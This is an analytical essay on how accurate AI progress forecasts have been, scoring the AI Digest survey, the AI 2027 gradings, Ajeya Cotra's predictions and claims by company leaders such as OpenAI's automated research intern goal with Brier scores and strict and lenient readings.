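The pattern of errors was different in the AI Digest survey, whose 421 respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most came through the website's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The respondents were already worried about fast AI progress. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

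The figures in brackets in the table include o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Cybench is a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
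|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

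The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. A forecast that o3's 71.7% would still be the top score there a year later would have been off by 9 points, while the median was off by 7. On public concern, "no change" was much more accurate than the median.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because the errors of two groups happened to offset each other. The median was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before o3's announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The later group had also started from a misleading figure, the 24% that o3 scored in OpenAI's own tests. Epoch AI, whose evaluations settled the question, never measured more than about 19% for the same model.

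Forecasts about OSWorld are harder to judge because the benchmark's maintainers keep changing it. An update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them rely on live web pages. The 86% coverage probably also overstates how well the respondents did, because Epoch AI seems to have calculated it before the outcome rose from 66.3% to 72.6%.

Forecasters made their clearest benchmark error on Cybench. Among the few dozen who explained their answers, some said the tasks looked hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, so their forecasts depended on what companies would publish as well as what models could do.

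Overall, 702 of the 906 valid ranges (77%) contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters. But the ranges covered only seven outcomes, and one unexpected result would make many of them wrong at once, so they are weaker evidence of calibration than 906 independent tests would be. Only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and they may have thought harder about their answers than the rest.

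### Revenue and public concern

The median revenue forecast was barely half the outcome, partly because the survey's starting point of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true combined figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

A forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times from the outdated figure of $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the gap, and the rest comes from underestimating growth. Respondents might also have confused annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue times twelve, with the total for the year. Epoch AI read the 33 written explanations and found nine that clearly used the annualised figure and two that clearly used the total. The other 22 were too vague to tell.

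By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem to reach 2%, perhaps because their own concern had grown. Epoch AI suspects that many picked a small round number.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the two groups scored about the same. The later group did slightly better, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.39). This undercuts an inference in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reasons that because respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for human-level machines was 2030, "naively" AI is on course for 2030. The same reasoning would put AI on course for later dates too, since the respondents who expected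 those dates were about as accurate on benchmarks.

The individual rankings should also be read with care, because 275 of the 413 forecasters answered after o3's announcement and knew about a large jump in two of the benchmarks. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project answered before the announcement. He came 41st overall, but 8th among the 138 people who had also answered by then. His colleague Eli Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

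A new AI Digest survey collected forecasts until 25 January 2026 on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Its questions resolve on 31 December 2026, so it has no results yet.

### Three risk ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of these questions resolved, all to yes.

| Rating | Median probability | Brier score |
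|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | 0.12 |

The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. This is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, because even if all three probabilities had been right and the questions independent, all three would have resolved yes about 12% of the time. The questions also weren't independent, since a single strong model can raise several ratings.

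The average also depends heavily on the rulings. Leaving out the disputed chemical and biological question would have given 0.14, and scoring the annulled persuasion question as a no would have given 0.23. Epoch AI's reading of the written explanations supports the view that respondents did misjudge biology. Many correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with basic training, which was the other way of reaching the high rating.

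OpenAI assigned the ratings itself. It had reasons to keep them low, because a high rating brings extra safeguards and bad publicity, but also to raise them as a precaution. Forecasters therefore had to predict both the models' abilities and how OpenAI would judge them.

### How fast the world is moving compared with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many checkable numbers, such as benchmark scores and company revenues for particular months. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared 15 of these with events up to the end of 2025. It estimated a "pace of progress" rather than using a scoring rule. A pace of 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. As an invented example, if a company's revenue doubles in six months in the scenario and in nine months in reality, the pace is 6/9, or 0.67.

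They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected the real dates to be somewhat later still, because growth in computing power and research staff should slow.

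The 65% depends on how they combined the predictions. They grouped them by subject and averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They preferred groups because they think the main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power will achieve. That is reasonable, but a method that can change the result from 65% to 84% should be chosen before anyone sees the results.

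#### The misdrawn graph

The time-horizon result depends on which version of the forecast is used. The authors had published a graph predicting the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, and they later found that they had drawn one of its curves wrongly. METR's time horizon at 80% success was advancing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model that the graph was meant to show.

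By the same measurements, then, reality was either a third behind the scenario or slightly ahead of it, depending on which path is used. The correct path is better evidence about the forecasters' reasoning, but readers in 2025 saw only the wrong one, and a forecasting platform that treats the published text as a contract would grade that one. The best solution is to report both figures, as the forecasters did.

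#### Other large gaps

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was further off. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June. The graders averaged revenue and valuation into one figure of 80%, although revenue was ahead of schedule and valuation was well behind.

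The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up the companies' own software research. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade is low mainly because the authors later lowered their estimate of the starting level. After publishing the scenario, they learned of a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. They now think the speedup at the end of 2025 was about as large as they had originally believed it was at the start of the scenario. The speedup may therefore have grown quickly all year and still received a very low grade. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is arguably too harsh on the forecast.

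#### Why a pace isn't a proper score

A proper score needs a probability, and the scenario doesn't give one. An author who thought the story 90% likely would get the same grade as one who thought it 10% likely. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for a rapid acceleration of AI by AI, but that his median had already moved to 2028 and other authors' medians were later. It suggests reading the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". On that reading, there is about an 80% chance that events will move more slowly than in the scenario.

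A pace of 65% might even have been a good result for Kokotajlo. His median implied a pace of roughly 69%, since the middle of 2027 is about 27 months after April 2025 and the middle of 2028 is about 39. To be scored on this, he would have needed to publish a distribution for each number in the story.

Paces are also awkward to average. If one measure moves twice as fast as predicted and another half as fast, their average pace is 1.25, which suggests events are ahead of the forecast even though the two errors are proportionally the same size. An average near 1 can also hide large misses in both directions that a Brier score or a CRPS would penalise.

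#### Later gradings

By August 2026 the estimate had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as their main figure. But they had also changed the method, dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on schedule. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise reflects faster progress.

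The AI Futures Project's biggest numerical error was on how prominent AI would become in public opinion. It thinks AI is much more prominent than a year earlier and wonders whether it picked the wrong survey to measure this. It may be right, but a forecaster who had missed would also want to believe that. Some predictions without numbers failed too. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's leading AI projects in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project believes it would have heard if this had happened. The predicted gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models was close to its current estimate of seven months.

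In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used a different measure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They cite an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If that is right, they calculate, AI's effect on the speed of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

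METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so "five months ahead" is the middle of a very wide range. The blogger thezvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Within nine months, AI's speed-up of research went from being the scenario's worst miss to being the main evidence that the scenario was too slow. The two gradings measure slightly different things, but uncertain measurement probably explains much of the change.

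Other scenarios have been graded more simply. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks the essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to skew the verdicts later. However, a count of verdicts doesn't account for how bold each prediction was.

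### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. She reviewed her answers in a January 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She then published forecasts for the end of 2026.

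| Quantity | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR time horizon at 50% success | 15 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours |
| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $60bn | $110bn | $300bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | −10 | +4 | +8 |

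Cotra's percentile forecasts are much easier to score than a scenario, since the quantile loss can be applied to each percentile. She also gave probabilities for extreme events by the end of the year, including 10% for nearly full automation of AI research and 0.5% for a permanent loss of human control over some AI systems.

#### The early revision

By early March she considered the time-horizon forecast much too low. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model could at least sometimes solve 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks, which take a person more than eight hours. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year.

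This was a large change for seven weeks. In January she had given about a 20% chance to anything above 40 hours, and now she thought it more likely than not. Even if 20% was right at the time, a revision this large could happen up to 40% of the time, so it doesn't by itself prove that the January forecast was poor. The forecast may never be fully scored, because METR's result of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is above her 20th percentile but can't be compared with her median.

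#### Ten tasks

Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. On 13 August she checked them on Planned Obsolescence with help from two AI models.

| Subject | Task at about 80% | Status in August | Task at about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
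| Organising | Plan a children's party for about 20 | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

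The Olympiad result is clear, because several AI systems got perfect scores in July. The dispute over the paper is about wording, which is a familiar problem. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with proofs verified by software, but critics said the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and says the prediction has failed "in spirit". A strict judge would say it hasn't, because the task was to write a paper.

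The wording of one task also changed. In January the AI had to match a top player of *Slay the Spire 2*, while in the August post it had to match a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is a clearer test and probably an easier one. The change didn't affect the result because AI had met neither standard, but a forecaster who judges her own questions has a lot of freedom in how she resolves them.

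Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her own probabilities give weaker support for this. About 60% of the forecast period had passed by 13 August. If her probabilities were sound, and each unfinished task was equally likely to be completed at any time, the expected number completed by then was 3.1 of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones, or 3.7 in all. The actual number was between two and five, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. Because AI improves during the year, she may have expected most of the successes in the autumn, in which case three or four by August would be early. She didn't say how she had spread her probabilities over the year.

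Each task that goes the way Cotra thought likely will have a Brier penalty of 0.04, and each surprise will have one of 0.64. Two surprises in ten would give an average of 0.16, which is what she should expect if her probabilities are right. Four would give 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50%. Cotra notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so good results on them wouldn't carry over directly to her forecasts about automating research.

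### Who answers, and how far ahead

The errors in these records don't all point in the same direction.

| Record | Benchmarks | Money | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy tournament, to 2023 | Too low | Slightly too high, within chance | Computing power and papers too high |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Two close, two too low, one too high | Revenue much too low | Public concern too high |
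| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | SWE-bench too high | Revenue slightly too low, valuation too high | AI's speed-up of research too high |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Mostly too high | Revenue much too low | Public concern too high |

The Open Philanthropy tournament fits the common view that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical effects, but in 2025 forecasts of revenue, the most concrete practical effect in the table, were much too low. The last three rows aren't independent, though. They cover the same year, Cotra answered the survey, and people who wrote *AI 2027* both helped to run it and took part in it.

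The benchmark forecasts for 2025 were clearly better than those in the 2022 tournament, where both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. One possible explanation is that the AI Digest survey attracted people who expected fast progress, and they turned out to be right. But survey respondents who expected human-level machines later forecast the benchmarks just as well, and those who answered before o3's announcement underestimated FrontierMath even though they came from the same enthusiastic group. Neither finding rules out this explanation, because even the survey's sceptics mostly expected human-level machines by 2040, far earlier than many superforecasters do.

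The survey also looked only one year ahead, while the 2022 questions looked two or three years ahead. An error in the expected growth rate compounds over time. If revenue grows 4.8 times a year, a forecast that assumes 3.4 times will be too low by a factor of 1.4 after one year and 2.8 after three. Yet Prieto found no loss of accuracy between horizons of under one year and about two, and the LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were well short of actual results within weeks.

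Forecasts may depend more on what forecasters had just seen than on either of the other two factors. The announcement of o3 moved the median forecast for FrontierMath from well below the eventual score to slightly above it within weeks, in the same survey and with much the same kind of respondent. People answering in 2022 had not yet seen ChatGPT. The evidence best supports this explanation, but it comes largely from one benchmark. Separating this factor from the other two would require asking superforecasters and AI Digest's readers identical questions in the same month, with deadlines one and three years away.

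## Company timelines treated as forecasts

Cotra put probabilities on her forecasts for 2026, so anyone can score them. Company leaders rarely give probabilities. They announce a date, often for a loosely defined achievement, so a reader who wants to check the forecast later must first work out what the speaker committed to.

### Four kinds of statement

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he saw about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. This forecast gives a probability that people can score at the end of 2030, but it does not commit him to AGI arriving by then.

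In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, but it gave no probability. "Expected" presumably means more likely than not, so the forecast will have been wrong if that period passes without powerful AI, but nobody can measure how wrong without a probability.

An internal goal commits a company to trying, so a company that misses one hasn't said anything false. But announcing a goal implies that success is a real possibility, so a company that announced a goal while privately giving it a 1% chance would be misleading people.

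A conditional claim commits the speaker only to the link between the condition and the result, and sometimes that link is trivial. Jack Clark's *Import AI 455* (2026) reports that the length of task AI could complete half the time, on METR's measure, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. Suppose a company announces that if this length doubles every four months, AI will do month-long tasks by the middle of 2027. The claim can't fail, because the result follows from the condition by arithmetic: going from 12 hours to 160, about one working month, takes 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months. "If we receive the chips we have ordered, our system will do month-long tasks by mid-2027" would be a real forecast, because the chips could arrive and the system could still fall short.

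### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had "internal goals" of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips that train and run AI models). The goal for March 2028 was "a true automated AI researcher". He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". On a livestream he called both dates "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

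Altman did not explain in his post what an intern would have to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific in a spring 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He distinguished the intern from the full researcher by how long the system can work autonomously and how specific its instructions have to be. He expected the 2026 system to carry out particular technical ideas, such as running an evaluation differently, but not to act on a request like "Go improve model capability". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* also quotes him describing the intern as a system to which people can delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days".

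Pachocki's remarks help a scorer because he made them months before the deadline, when OpenAI couldn't yet adjust the definition to match the result.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. The task length matches what Pachocki had said, but the definition no longer includes the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. "Under human direction" could mean that a person assigns the task or that a person keeps correcting the work. The first meaning is closer to Pachocki's emphasis on autonomy.

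### What the published figures cover

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks that researchers had given them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed a human to intervene at least once. Four to eight hours is the time a person would need, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports, not the time the agents took, as Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

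Interventions are consistent with OpenAI's September definition, since human interns need help too. The lack of figures for longer tasks is a bigger problem. The definition mentions tasks that take "a few days", perhaps 24 working hours, but the longest tasks for which the announcement gives a result take four to eight hours.

An update followed on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It reports how often agents succeeded without help.

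| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling task length cut the odds of success by a little over a third, from 0.85 to 0.54. If the odds kept falling by the same proportion with each further doubling, agents would complete about 17% of three-day tasks on their own. This estimate extrapolates from only two groups of tasks, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

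Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). If researchers have learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same.

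The evidence for tasks of several days comes from employees' accounts. Pachocki said AI could do in a weekend experiments that had once taken him a week of coding. In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In an internal survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to getting help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. These people know the work well, but they work for the company whose claim is in question, and none of the accounts shows how often long tasks succeed.

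### Ramez Naam's reading of the same data

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam found that from January to July, OpenAI's agents working without help fell below 80% success on tasks that would take a person more than about 15 minutes. On shorter tasks, they succeeded 86% of the time. *AI 2027* had implied that by July 2026 agents would reach 80% success on tasks 44 times as long, or about 11 hours. Naam concluded that AI was far from running research by itself.

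He repeated the exercise in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

Naam's result depends heavily on the 80% standard. At 50% success, the November figures imply a task length of a little over two hours, about eight times as long as at 80%. OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate, so neither standard is official. The 80% standard can also hide progress. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October, while Naam's estimate went from 15 minutes to 16. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the comparison is imperfect. If many short tasks fail because the instructions were unclear, a better model won't raise the 80% figure much.

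His comparison with METR's time horizons is weaker still, as he partly acknowledges. METR measures how long tasks take programmers with general skills, and an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times faster. His narrower point about the intern is well supported, though, because the published results fall well short of a few days at either the 50% or the 80% standard.

### Why OpenAI published, and what critics say

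OpenAI argues that the public can't debate how to control advanced AI without knowing how much AI already contributes to building it. It wants the law to require companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. It calls its measurements preliminary and warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as the activity it measured. Naam, despite his scepticism, praises OpenAI's openness and criticises Anthropic for releasing less.

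Critics mainly object that OpenAI graded itself. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. Gear Live also objects that the evidence is mostly about spending. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn describes that ratio as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured how long agents ran, not how much they produced. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly interprets the ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

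OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that it met its own definition, but outsiders could find the gap between its results and that definition only because the company published the success rates. Without them, the announcement would have been harder to criticise and much less informative.

### How to score a claim without a probability

A scorer can still learn something from such a claim by working in this order:

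1. Copy the original words and their date, and note which kind of statement they are.
2. Write a strict and a lenient reading, using only what the speaker had said before the outcome.
3. Write down the range of probabilities that the wording could reasonably express.
4. Check the outcome under both readings, score it across the whole range, and report where the verdict changes.

A claim has to be interpreted before its outcome is known, because once it has failed, critics will be tempted to read it strictly and supporters to read it leniently. For an old claim, the best substitute is to have someone who doesn't know what happened interpret the original wording. This is hardly possible for famous claims, so verdicts on them deserve less trust.

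The last step is easier with a rival forecast for comparison. Under the Brier score, the speaker beats the rival by giving a higher probability to an event that happens or a lower probability to one that doesn't. The scorer therefore only needs to know whether the speaker's probability was above or below the rival's.

On a lenient reading, the research intern goal requires agents to complete some research tasks of a few days under human direction, and the employees' accounts support resolving it as yes. A strict reading requires agents to finish most such tasks without help, and the extrapolation to 17% points to a no. "Plausible" and "we may totally fail" could reasonably express any probability from 20% to 70%.

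| Reading | Outcome | Brier score at 20% | Brier score at 70% | Beats a forecast of 50% if Altman's probability was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Yes | 0.64 | 0.09 | Above 50% |
| Strict | Probably no | 0.04 | 0.49 | Below 50% |

As the probability attributed to Altman rises, his forecast goes from poor to good near the middle of the range under the lenient reading, and from good to poor under the strict one. It is fair to say that OpenAI met its goal on a lenient reading, but the case is very weak evidence of how well he forecast.

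### Claims that have come due

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. On a strict reading, the first forecast meant 90% of all new code by September 2025, and it failed. OpenAI reports that even its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. That spring, OpenAI's Pachocki said the company used its Codex tool for "the majority" of its coding.

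On a lenient reading, Amodei meant code at companies like his own. He said in October 2025 that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic, but the company later gave a lower figure. It says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged (accepted into the company's shared code) in May 2026, and *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, in News India Times, cites the same figure. Amodei may have been counting differently or thinking of particular teams, so the verdict on the lenient reading is disputed.

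He gave no probability for the 90% claim, but his wording, "I think we will be there", suggests one between 60% and 95%. On the strict reading, the claim was false, so the forecast's Brier score is between 0.36 and 0.90. Any score in that range is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received.

But Amodei was more right than most people about where coding was heading. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by nearly 80 percentage points in May 2026, while "essentially all" was wrong by less than 20. His dates were too early, but he correctly predicted a very large change, at least at his own company.

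Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". By the end of 2025, AI had not beaten the best person at every kind of mental work, as a strict reading requires, or even in most intellectual fields, as a lenient reading does. One of the most impressive AI results of 2025 was a gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad, which about one in twelve of the teenage contestants also achieves. "Probably" covers roughly 55% to 90%, so the forecast's Brier score is between 0.30 and 0.81, again worse across the whole range than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

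In January 2026 Musk gave a new date of the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. A forecaster can move a date back as time passes without being inconsistent, as the constant-hazard forecasts showed. But if they repeatedly say an event is more likely than not to happen within the next year or two, it should happen by the deadline more than half the time.

Claims about the "singularity" can't be scored as right or wrong unless the term is defined. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus complains that neither Altman nor Musk defined it. He considers several possible definitions, including technology that has escaped human control and machines that surpass people at every intellectual activity, and argues that AI meets none of them.

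Altman has one clear success. In the same October 2025 post as the intern goal, he wrote that OpenAI expected its systems might make small discoveries in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with proofs checked by software. In September, OpenAI reported a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. If the proof stands, a big discovery came more than a year ahead of his schedule. If "we expect" and "may" together mean a probability between 50% and 90%, the forecast's Brier score is between 0.25 and 0.01, which is at least as good as the score for a 50% forecast.

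### Claims that are still open

Anthropic defines "powerful AI" as a system that can match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, work alone for hours, days or even weeks, and control physical tools through a computer. The company's forecast of "early 2027" comes due in a few months if "early" ends in March.

On a strict reading, one system must do all of this. The evidence is most favourable in mathematics and least favourable in long independent work. Naam notes that in Anthropic's chart of its AI research, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks but completes none autonomously. The forecast would resolve yes by March on this reading only if that changed very rapidly. A lenient reading that required only Nobel-level results in several fields might already be close to being met, which is a good reason to choose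 a reading before March.

Hassabis's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is the easiest to score but the least revealing, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 whether or not the event happens. It can still be compared with other forecasts. The Metaculus date of October 2032 for the first general AI system implies a chance below 50% by the end of 2030, so Hassabis will score better than Metaculus if AGI arrives by then and worse if it doesn't. This comparison assumes that both mean the same thing by AGI, but Hassabis usually describes a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, while Metaculus uses a list of tests.

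There are already several descriptions of the AI researcher that OpenAI plans to have by March 2028. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review about a system of many agents that could tackle hard problems in mathematics, physics, biology and economics, "a whole research lab in a data center". In September 2026 OpenAI described a narrower system that advances AI and its safety "under human supervision". Kahn, in his report, takes the researcher to be a system that could set its own research questions.

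Because the outcome is unknown, a scorer can fix the readings properly now. For example:

- **Lenient:** given a research question about AI, the system completes a project that would take a skilled person a month, at least half the time, with human supervision.
- **Strict:** the system chooses its own questions, works in at least three sciences, and produces results that outside experts accept, without anyone correcting it along the way.

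The trend shows only that the lenient version of the goal is conceivable. The odds of unaided success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose 3.6-fold in the seven months to October. If they kept rising at that rate until March 2028, the success rate on those tasks would reach 92%. The rate on month-long tasks would then be between 30% and 57%, depending on whether success falls with task length more as it did in March or as it did in October. This estimate relies on one extrapolation built on another, and it doesn't account for OpenAI's warning about which tasks researchers delegate.

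Other evidence on the pace of progress is mixed. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But this was one well-defined task, and people worked alongside the AI throughout. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, which will also make a ruling in 2028 more difficult.

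The source of research ideas may matter more than speed. OpenAI's staff credited people with all the central ideas in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

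Outside forecasts fall on both sides of March 2028. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top human experts as July 2027, while ronbodkin's own model gives February 2029. The two models differ mainly in how fast they assume AI learns to judge whether a measured improvement is useful outside the test. Nobody has measured that speed directly, and using the AI Futures Project's assumption moves ronbodkin's date 20 months earlier, to June 2027. The blogger thezvi would be surprised if AI research were not at least close to fully automated by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

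Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the underlying dispute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went within a few years from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply that each step of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Patel's comparison fits the parts of AI research with quick, clear feedback, such as making code run faster, but it is less convincing for deciding which questions are worth months of work.

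| Claim | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Probability the wording suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern by September 2026 | Probably no | Yes | 20% to 70% |
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | No | Disputed | 60% to 95% |
| AI smarter than any human in 2025 | No | No | 55% to 90% |
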